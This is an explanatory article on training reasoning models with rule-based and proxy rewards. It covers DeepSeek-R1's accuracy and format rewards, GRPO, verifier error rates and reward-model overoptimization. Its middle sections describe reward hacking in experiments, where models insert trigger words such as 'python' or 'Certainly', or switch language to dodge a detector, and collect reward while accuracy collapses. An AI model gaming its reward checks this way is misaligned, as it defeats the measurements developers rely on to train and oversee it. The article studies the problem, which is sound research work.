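# Coherence, completeness and fluency as rewards for reasoning models, and where they fail

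## What is a rule-based reward, and what was DeepSeek-R1 rewarded for?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at length, before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download, and described its training in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

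What the model learns therefore depends on what the reward measures. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the scoring procedure can compare the model's answer with it. Many questions have no known answer, so developers reward qualities they can check without one, such as layout, length, freedom from contradiction, agreement with the model's other attempts, coverage of a checklist, or style. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers reward in place of the quality they want. DeepSeek's own paper contradicts the popular explanation that DeepSeek-R1's developers needed only proxies, with rules about coherence, completeness and fluency taking the place of correct answers.

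### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to its probability, so two attempts at the same question will usually differ, and one may be right and the other wrong. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model worked examples and adjust its parameters until it is likely to produce the same words. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and developers supply only a way to score them. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

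Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, set out the basic update. For a question q, the policy produces G answers, and training moves the parameters in the direction

(1/G) × the sum, over all G answers o, of r(o) × ∇ log π(o | q)

Here π(o | q) is the probability that the policy gives to answer o, and ∇ log π(o | q) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The update weights this change by the reward r(o) alone, so two answers with the same reward get the same weight, however different their content.

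Raw rewards make for noisy training, so most methods compare each answer with some expectation of how well it should have scored. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network for this purpose, the critic, which predicts the reward to come. A critic is usually about as large as the policy and costs a great deal of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It drops the critic and judges each answer against the other answers to the same question:

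A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

A is the answer's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's mean reward, measured in standard deviations of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

GRPO also limits how far the policy can move at once. Let ρ be the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For each answer, training maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where clip keeps ρ within a narrow band around 1. Past the edge of that band, making a good answer even more likely, or a bad one even less likely, does not increase the value being maximised. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy. When DeepSeek applied the method to a model with 32 billion parameters,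 it trained for more than 10,000 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, or 512 answers in all.

When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, every token in the answer receives the same advantage. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that tangents and dead ends on the way to a correct answer therefore earn the same reward as the steps that produced it. He thinks it is strange to train on outcomes alone and then conclude that the model has learned something about the process.

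### One group of four answers

DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. The model received two rewards, which were added together at equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, whatever the reasoning contained.

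Suppose that each reward is worth one point and the question is what twelve pens cost when a shop sells three for £2. The correct answer is £8. The policy produces four answers. Two put their reasoning between the markers and give £8. The third uses the markers correctly but treats £2 as the price of a single pen and gives £24. The fourth makes the same mistake and omits the markers.

| Answer | Reward, accuracy plus format | Advantage | Reward, format alone | Advantage |
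|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8, formatted | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.58 |
| £24, formatted | 1 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.58 |
| £8, formatted | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.58 |
| £24, unformatted | 0 | −1.51 | 0 | −1.73 |

With both rewards in place, the group's mean is 1.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.83. Training reinforces the two correct answers and discourages both wrong ones, the unformatted one more strongly. With the format reward alone, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The formatted but wrong answer of £24 then has the same advantage as the two correct answers of £8, so training reinforces all three equally.

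The same arithmetic shows that adding an accuracy reward does not always stop GRPO from reinforcing wrong answers for their format. If the question is too hard and all four answers are wrong, but three are formatted, the combined rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are the same as with the format reward alone. This can happen even when one answer is correct. A group with one correct formatted answer, one wrong formatted answer and two wrong unformatted ones has rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The wrong formatted answer gets an advantage of +0.30 because its reward is above the group's average, which is the only standard GRPO uses. This matters most early in training, while many answers still lack the format. Once every answer has it, the format reward adds the same point to each and no longer affects the advantages.

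Shrinking the proxy's reward does not solve this either. The formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so when only format varies within a group, a format reward of 0.01 points produces the same advantages as one of 1 point. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes this division because the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

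The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because none is above or below the group's average. Kambhampati gives the example of a model that makes 15 guesses, all of them wrong, and so gets no learning signal from an accuracy reward. R1-Zero could learn from its successes because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already produced some correct answers to hard questions. The first version of DeepSeek's paper reports that R1-Zero's single-attempt score on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. A later version gives R1-Zero's score as 77.9%.

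### Rules, learned models and answer keys

Accuracy and format rewards are both rule-based, meaning that a fixed program or written rule computes the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, contrasts them with learned rewards, in which a separate model trained on human preferences or labels scores the answer. A program always gives the same answer the same score and takes almost no compute to run, but a learned model can score things that no program can, such as helpfulness.

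A program or a learned model can compute a reward, and either may or may not use an answer key. An answer key, also called the ground truth, is the set of known correct answers or tests against which a program or a person can check an output. An accuracy reward needs one. In the notation of *CPMobius* (2026), this reward is r(y) = 1[y = y\*], which equals 1 when the model's answer y matches the correct answer y\* and 0 otherwise. A format reward is also computed by a program but doesn't need an answer key. Some learned models use an answer key and others don't, and DeepSeek used all four combinations at some point in making R1.

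| Kind of reward or check | What computes the score | Needs an answer key | Where DeepSeek used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | A program | Yes | Reinforcement on reasoning questions |
| Format reward | A program | No | Reinforcement on reasoning questions |
| Comparison with a reference answer | A language model | Yes | Choosing examples for fine-tuning R1 |
| Preference reward | A trained reward model | No | The last stage of R1's training, on general questions |

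DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards, but that does not mean the rules could work without correct answers. The popular account conflates these two distinctions.

This kind of training is commonly called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, but the name does not specify what is verified. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to train large reasoning models after their initial training on text, and uses the name for training in which programs check whether an answer is correct. *CPMobius* uses the name more broadly, including rewards that treat the model's own most common answer as if it were correct.

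### The account in which no answers were needed

Coherence, completeness and fluency come from *Breaking down the DeepSeek-R1 training process*, an explainer for general readers by the software company Vellum, last updated on 24 January 2025, days after R1's release. Vellum writes that GRPO removes the critic and scores the model's attempts by "predefined rules like coherence and/or fluency". It defines coherence as whether the answer makes sense, completeness as whether it is in the right format, and fluency as whether it matches the expected style. For mathematics, Vellum says R1-Zero could earn reward for adhering to mathematical principles or for logical consistency, "even without knowing the exact answer".

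An answer is coherent when its parts don't contradict each other and each step follows from earlier ones. It is complete when it contains everything a reader expects or a checklist requires. It is fluent when it reads well and has the expected style and language. Groundedness is a separate quality: the match between an answer's statements and the question, the sources or the world. The formatted answer of £24 can have the first three qualities without being grounded. Its reasoning is coherent, because twelve pens do cost £24 if one costs £2, and it can state the price, the calculation and the total in faultless English. But it is based on a misreading of the question, which nobody can detect from the answer alone.

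*DeepSeek-R1* describes something else. The accuracy reward and the format reward carry equal weight, and the signal for reasoning rests on whether the final answer is correct against the ground truth, with no constraint on the reasoning that leads there. The supplementary material lists the questions that DeepSeek used and how it scored them:

- 26,000 mathematics questions, each with a reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
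- 17,000 competition programming problems, which a program must solve within the limits set by hidden test cases, and 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects, each with unit tests that the corrected code must pass.
- 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, mostly chemistry and biology, with a reward for choosing the correct option.
- 15,000 logic problems, all of a kind that a program can mark automatically.

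Each of these has an answer key, and DeepSeek created keys where it lacked them. It used a separate set of programming problems to prepare R1's first worked examples, but the original test cases for these problems were not public. So DeepSeek had an earlier model write candidate tests, discarded those that correct submissions failed, and kept tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. It would have had little reason to do this if checking for logical consistency had been enough.

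DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from the training questions because their correctness is difficult to determine. A proof consists of steps that must follow from one another, and it has no final number to check. If R1-Zero's reward had checked logical consistency, proofs would have been the most natural material for it.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, which also suggests that it was not rewarded for fluency. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. Of Vellum's three rules, only completeness resembles a reward that R1-Zero received, because Vellum's explainer uses the word in an unusual sense, to mean "the right format". DeepSeek paired that format reward with a check on the answer.

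The misreading is understandable given DeepSeek's wording. The first version of its paper described reasoning "without any supervised data", which Vellum took to mean training with no labelled data. DeepSeek meant that R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate, but its training data still included the final answers. Vellum's own primer on reinforcement learning, a few paragraphs earlier, has a correct example, in which a model that sees "2 + 2 =" earns a point for "4" and loses one for anything else.

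The other source of confusion is the critic. A critic only predicts the reward, so removing it doesn't settle where the reward comes from. Vellum describes the critic as a coach that evaluates the model's moves against labelled data, which can make it seem that a method without a critic needs no labels. In *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, the scores came from a trained reward model. GRPO can use any number a developer assigns to an answer, and it contains no rules about coherence or anything else.

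Later news coverage matches the paper. Science News reports that the reward algorithm for mathematics checks the model's output against the correct answer, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says that the process rewarded the model for reaching correct answers. Attempts to reproduce R1 provide firmer evidence about which of the two rewards matters more. Some of the projects that Zhang and colleagues survey used only accuracy rewards. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, found that the model still learned the desired format quickly when given a well-designed prompt.

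### Why DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of reasoning

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not rewarding R1-Zero with scores from a model trained to recognise good reasoning. Retraining a reward model takes more computing resources and complicates the process, and a neural reward model may be vulnerable to reward hacking when training runs at large scale. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the developers meant the reward to measure.

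In one DeepSeek run that used its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces competition programming problems fell. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model: over long training, a policy learns to produce what the reward model overrates. For tasks such as writing, where DeepSeek had no reliable reward signal, it relied on human-made examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

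DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning and are the closest it came to a reward for coherence. It lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labelling gave poor results, labelling by hand would not scale, and using a learned model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". DeepSeek adds that such models help choose among finished answers, and that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

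This is a case against learned rewards that have no answer key. DeepSeek reports that two kinds of check stood up well to reward hacking: rule-based rewards, and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one, at least where the answers are short and well defined. Both rely on an answer key. A reward isn't protected from hacking just because it is rule-based. *What Broke & Why* claims that programs are hard to game, provided that the proxy equals the goal. A program that runs adequate tests on code comes close to meeting that condition, but one that looks for two markers does not. Zhang and colleagues note that format rewards, though rule-based, may encourage reward hacking.

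The mistaken account is appealing because answer keys are scarce outside mathematics, programming and examinations. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* lists chemistry, healthcare, engineering, law, biology, business and economics as fields to which R1-Zero-style training does not naturally extend, because no rule can verify the answers. If coherence, completeness and fluency could stand in for correct answers, developers could train a reasoning model in any of these fields with a few simple checks.

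DeepSeek did not run that experiment, so we can't tell from its results how it would have turned out. The group of four gives a first prediction for the simplest such rule, a format reward. The model would learn to put the markers in every answer. All rewards would then be equal and learning would stop, without the reward ever having favoured £8 over £24. Checks on coherence, completeness or style test for more than two markers, and correct answers may pass them more often than wrong ones, so training on those checks alone could turn out differently.

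## When does training on an imperfect check lead towards correct answers?

A check on coherence, completeness or style will accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. Training on such a check can still raise accuracy if the check is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically and tests the result on programming problems.

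Their model divides a policy's answers into correct and wrong. The check accepts a fixed share of the correct answers, the true-positive rate (TPR), and a fixed share of the wrong ones, the false-positive rate (FPR). An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected answer earns 0. The difference between the two rates is

J = TPR − FPR

This is Youden's index, which William Youden introduced in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a check that accepts everything or decides at random, and negative for a check that is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

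### From acceptance rates to advantages

Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. The overall pass rate, which is also the average reward, is

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − pJ

Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Correct answers earn TPR on average and wrong answers earn FPR, so in a large group their average advantages under GRPO are

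- correct answers: (TPR − q)/σ = pJ/σ
- wrong answers: (FPR − q)/σ = −(1 − p)J/σ

The gap between them is J/σ. Since σ is positive whenever rewards vary, the sign of J alone determines which kind of answer training reinforces. Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the gap is J.

Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers are correct, and that a check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. J, the difference between these two acceptance rates, is 0.3. Out of 100 answers, the check accepts 27 correct and 42 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 0.69 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. The average advantage is about 0.45 for correct answers and −0.20 for wrong ones, a gap of about 0.65. Most of the rewarded answers are wrong, but training still moves the policy towards correct answers because the check is more likely to accept a correct answer than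 a wrong one.

Now suppose the wrong answers are more polished than the correct ones, and the check accepts 90% of the wrong answers but only 70% of the correct ones. J is −0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.37 and the gap is about −0.55, so training makes wrong answers more common. The pass rate is 0.84, higher than before, so a developer who saw only the pass rate would think this policy was doing better.

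In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at a rate proportional to −(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)², so learning is slow when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are correct. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers keeps shrinking towards zero, however many errors the check makes, though training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect check. At J = 0 the policy drifts without direction, and below zero the share of wrong answers grows towards one.

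To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They ran tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
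| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at the point the model predicts. The claim about the final outcome has less support, because the runs with errors had not caught up with the error-free run when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, and the formula suggests why. When most programs are wrong, a check that accepts 70% of them raises σ, because rewards then vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to correctness. At the model's starting accuracy, the gap J/σ is about 0.7 for that check and about 1.6 for the one that rejects 70% of correct programs. The difference is smaller in the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, because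 the stricter check often rejects a whole group and the model then learns nothing from it.

### Errors that fall at random

These experiments flipped verdicts at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question and on what the answer contains, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid a word, but it can't influence which verdicts are flipped at random.

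*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flipped rewards. When they flipped half of the rewards, so that J was 0, the model did not learn.

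But a positive J doesn't guarantee success. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another developer, collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also find that random errors lower the final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues explain the penalty's effect with equations in which the policy stops at a mixture of correct and wrong answers, where the reward and the penalty balance.

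The usual argument for tolerating random errors, that they average out over a group, requires the errors in a group to be independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found that they are not. Xin scored 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics questions with rule-based checks and measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. At that correlation, eight answers carry about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Answers to the same question often have the same form, so a check that misreads one square root is likely to misread the others. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers that differed only in units or percent signs.

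Xin did not train a model on these rewards and cautions that some of the correlation may come from question difficulty, which is the same for all answers in a group. Errors shared by a whole group may also do less damage than scattered ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

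### When one kind of wrong answer always passes

The calculation with two acceptance rates treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose the earlier check's 60% acceptance rate for wrong answers is an average over two kinds. A fifth of the wrong answers are polished, and the check accepts all of them. The rest are plain, and it accepts half. J is still 0.3, but the advantages change.

| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Share accepted | Average advantage |
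|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Wrong and polished | 14% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Wrong and plain | 56% | 50% | −0.41 |

Training reinforces the polished wrong answers most strongly. Suppose each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage. At first, correct and polished wrong answers both become more common at the expense of plain wrong ones, and accuracy climbs from 30% to about 50%. By then, four-fifths of the wrong answers are polished, so the check accepts 90% of wrong answers, the same rate as for correct ones, and J has fallen to 0. After that, J is negative and accuracy falls towards zero. The pass rate rises throughout, from 69% to 90% and then towards 100%.

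A measurement of J therefore holds only for the kind of answers the policy was giving at the time. Gupta and Joshi report that a check that uses no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Its false-positive rate thus rose from 32% to 83%, so J could stay positive only if the check accepted more than 83% of correct answers from the stronger models. These figures compare different models, so they show only that such a shift is possible, not how fast it would happen in training.

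### The first measurement of the rise and fall

This pattern of improvement followed by decline is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it carefully for language models, using learned rewards based on human preferences. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, used these as proxies to improve a policy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

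The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the scores against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. They tried two ways of improving the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed these curves:

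- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit of following the proxy, and β how quickly that benefit wears off. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, so the decline came later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

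Gao and colleagues also show why random error can't explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Choosing answers that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the gold score by an average of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points, where Var is the variance. More noise makes this fraction smaller, but it can't make it negative. Some of the effort goes into selecting lucky scores, and the rest still improves the answers. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must be wrong in some consistent way. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it will go on scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

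Because the gold standard was a model, the experiment could not measure errors that model shared with its proxies, or the difference between its preferences and what people want. Later work has found a curve of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

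Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to find out how far a policy can safely move. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the distance the policy has moved, measured by KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks a decline. Doubling the safe distance therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

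### Which errors a policy exploits

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Egashira and colleagues could choose what their check got wrong, because they used sums with known answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built the errors into the check themselves. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, then tested each on 500 new sums.

| What the check got wrong | Qwen, correct answers | OLMo, correct answers |
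|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers containing a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

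Both models began at about 20%. With random errors in the check, Qwen scored a few points lower, and OLMo's score fell somewhat more. Systematically rejecting correct answers did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the check rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the detector misidentify the language.

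Systematically accepting wrong answers was much more damaging, and how much depended on what else changed when the model learned the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. Once every answer contained the word, all rewards were equal and learning stopped, so accuracy levelled off. When the trigger was "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, which was nearly always wrong.

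The collapse under "python" doesn't fit the two-rate model. This check accepted every correct answer, with or without the word, so J could fall to 0 but never below it. A likely reason for the mismatch is that Rad and colleagues treat different kinds of answer as separate options, while a language model produces them all with the same parameters. Rewarding code on a sum the model was getting wrong also makes it write code for sums it could have done by ordinary arithmetic.

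Egashira and colleagues propose a measure called the conditional advantage, which captures part of this. It is the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would have had under a perfect check, and it is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest. They then did 51 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau. For phrases with a negative one, the outcome depended on how common they were at the start. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it brought accuracy down to 2%, and the model repeated its instructions endlessly. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. It disappeared from the answers during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

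The error rate at the start of training does not predict these outcomes. Accuracy can collapse even when the check accepts very few wrong answers at first and J is close to 1. Egashira and colleagues also restricted the check that accepted answers close to the correct value, so that it accepted only answers on one side of that value. The restricted check accepted fewer wrong answers and so had a higher J, but the models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

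It matters more whether the trigger is rewarded as reliably as a correct answer. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect check. A correct answer always earned the reward, so its expected reward was higher. Using a perfect check at every tenth step mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse took one at every second step.

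Researchers planted these errors in a single arithmetic task. The pattern was the same in a larger model with 32 billion parameters, but real checks make several kinds of error at once.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that already existed in a benchmark's tests. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, with five runs rewarded for passing the original tests and five for passing the added ones. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the method and success criterion before the runs began.

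The models trained on the leaky tests collected 8.37 points more reward. On new problems, scored with the added tests, they did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points worse to 0.42 points better. This met Zhang's criterion of a loss below 1.5 points. But the original tests did reward wrong programs, as Zhang found by examining all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed them and failed the added tests. Zhang judged 48% of these programs to be actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the added tests or time limits.

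The original tests distinguish correct programs from wrong ones on average, so J is positive, and Rad and colleagues' model correctly predicts that wrong programs will not take over. It also predicts that wrong programs will gradually disappear, but in two of the three model families that Zhang trained, their share of the rewarded programs stayed flat. Zhang then trained two of the families for 800 steps and again found no growth in that share, although for one of them the evidence was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

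The models don't seem to have learned to exploit the leak. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and checking 16 samples per problem before training predicted fairly well which problems would leak. On the problem that leaked most persistently, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. They shared no trigger like "python" that a model could learn on one problem and use on the next. These results come from small models and short training runs, and a larger model might find a pattern that these did not.

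Checks on style or completeness may be easier to exploit than tests that some incorrect programs pass. A model can use a confident tone, a tidy layout or a full set of headings in its answer to any question, whereas an incorrect program that passes three tests for one problem is no use on another.

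## Why can rewarding format and length alone raise maths scores?

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded models only for the format and length of their answers to mathematics problems, and scores rose about as much as they did with rewards based on an answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, averaged 36.6% on three benchmarks before this training. It reached 51.6% with a format reward, 53.0% with an answer key and 56.8% with rewards for format and length. At face value, these figures suggest that DeepSeek could have trained its model without most of its answer keys.

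### A box and a curve

The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The format reward is 1 if the output contains a box and a program can parse the contents as mathematics, and 0 otherwise. A box containing "3/2" scores 1 whatever the question was, while an empty box or one containing "x +* 2" scores 0.

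The length reward depends on x, the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, and on p, the fraction at which the reward peaks:

- for x up to p: 1 − (1 − x/p)²
- for x above p: 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))²

Xin and colleagues set p to 0.5. The length reward is then 0.75 for an answer that uses a quarter of the maximum length, 1 for half, 0.5 for three-quarters and −1 for all of it. Well-formed answers receive the sum of the format and length rewards, up to 2, while malformed ones never receive more than 0.

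Xin and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, using eight answers per question. The questions came from either DeepScaleR, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, or the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. They then tested the models on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, an easier American competition. For these tests they used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token.

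### Fifteen steps, then a stall

For about the first 15 steps, training on format alone worked as well as training on the answer key. Those steps accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model then barely improved, even after 100 steps.

Youden's index J, the share of correct answers that a check accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, explains why scores rise and then stall. Suppose a format check accepts every correct answer but only half of the wrong ones, because the other half are malformed. J is then 0.5, and training favours correct answers. As the model learns the format, fewer wrong answers fail the check. Once every answer is well formed, J is 0 and learning stops.

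Xin and colleagues also measured format and accuracy on MATH-500 with sampled answers, which gives a rough estimate of the real J. Before training, 87.3% of answers were well formed and 61.7% were correct. If no malformed answer counted as correct, a third of the wrong answers were malformed, and J was about 0.33. After format-only training, 96.3% were well formed and 70.1% were correct, so J was about 0.12. Even this small J has little effect, because the model learns nothing from a group with no malformed answers. If malformed answers were spread evenly over questions, the share of groups of eight containing at least one would have fallen from about two-thirds to a quarter.

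The share of malformed answers fell by 9.0 points and accuracy rose by 8.4. A benchmark score depends on a program finding the final answer in the output, so a model can score higher by correctly formatting answers it could already work out. The similar size of the two changes fits this explanation, though averages can't show that the same answers account for both. Reinforcement learning wasn't essential, since accuracy reached 71.3% when Xin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own well-formed answers.

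A length reward still provides a training signal when the format check no longer distinguishes between answers, because well-formed answers still differ in length and GRPO scales up even small differences in reward. Between steps 30 and 100, answers grew 14.0% longer and average accuracy rose by 10.5%. Words such as "wait", "check" and "however" became more common, especially on hard problems, which Xin and colleagues interpret as deeper reasoning.

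The evidence for the length reward is mixed. Moving the curve's peak to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 gave averages between 55.4% and 57.4%. But when Xin and colleagues replaced the curve with two straight lines with the same peak and end values, the average was 51.0%, slightly below format alone. They conclude that the exact shape matters little, since 51.0% is close to the result with the answer key. But this modest change of shape also removed the whole advantage of adding a length reward.

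### Fifteen problems out of 613

The lead of 3.8 points over the answer key is small when counted in problems. The model trained on format and length solved two more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (33.3% against 26.7%), two more of the 83 AMC problems and 11 more of the 500 in MATH-500. In total, it solved 15 more out of 613, or 72.4% against 70.0%. The 3.8 points come from averaging the three percentages, which gives AIME the same weight as MATH-500, so the two AIME problems supply more than half of the lead. One version of *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* highlights a score of 40.0% on AIME 2024, which comes from training on MATH and is two problems higher than 33.3%. The abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference version gives 33.3%.

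Xin and colleagues report that, outside the Qwen family, rewarding format and length achieves 92% to 97% of the performance of answer-key training on Llama and Mistral models. These are ratios of final scores, so they include what the model could already do before training. The Mistral model reaches 72% by the same measure before any of this training. The last two columns below instead compare the gains over each starting score.

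| Model | Start | Format | Format and length | Answer key | Format's share of the answer key's gain | Format and length's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 87% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 91% | 123% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 77% | 78% |
| Llama (OctoThinker-8B) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 59% | 85% |
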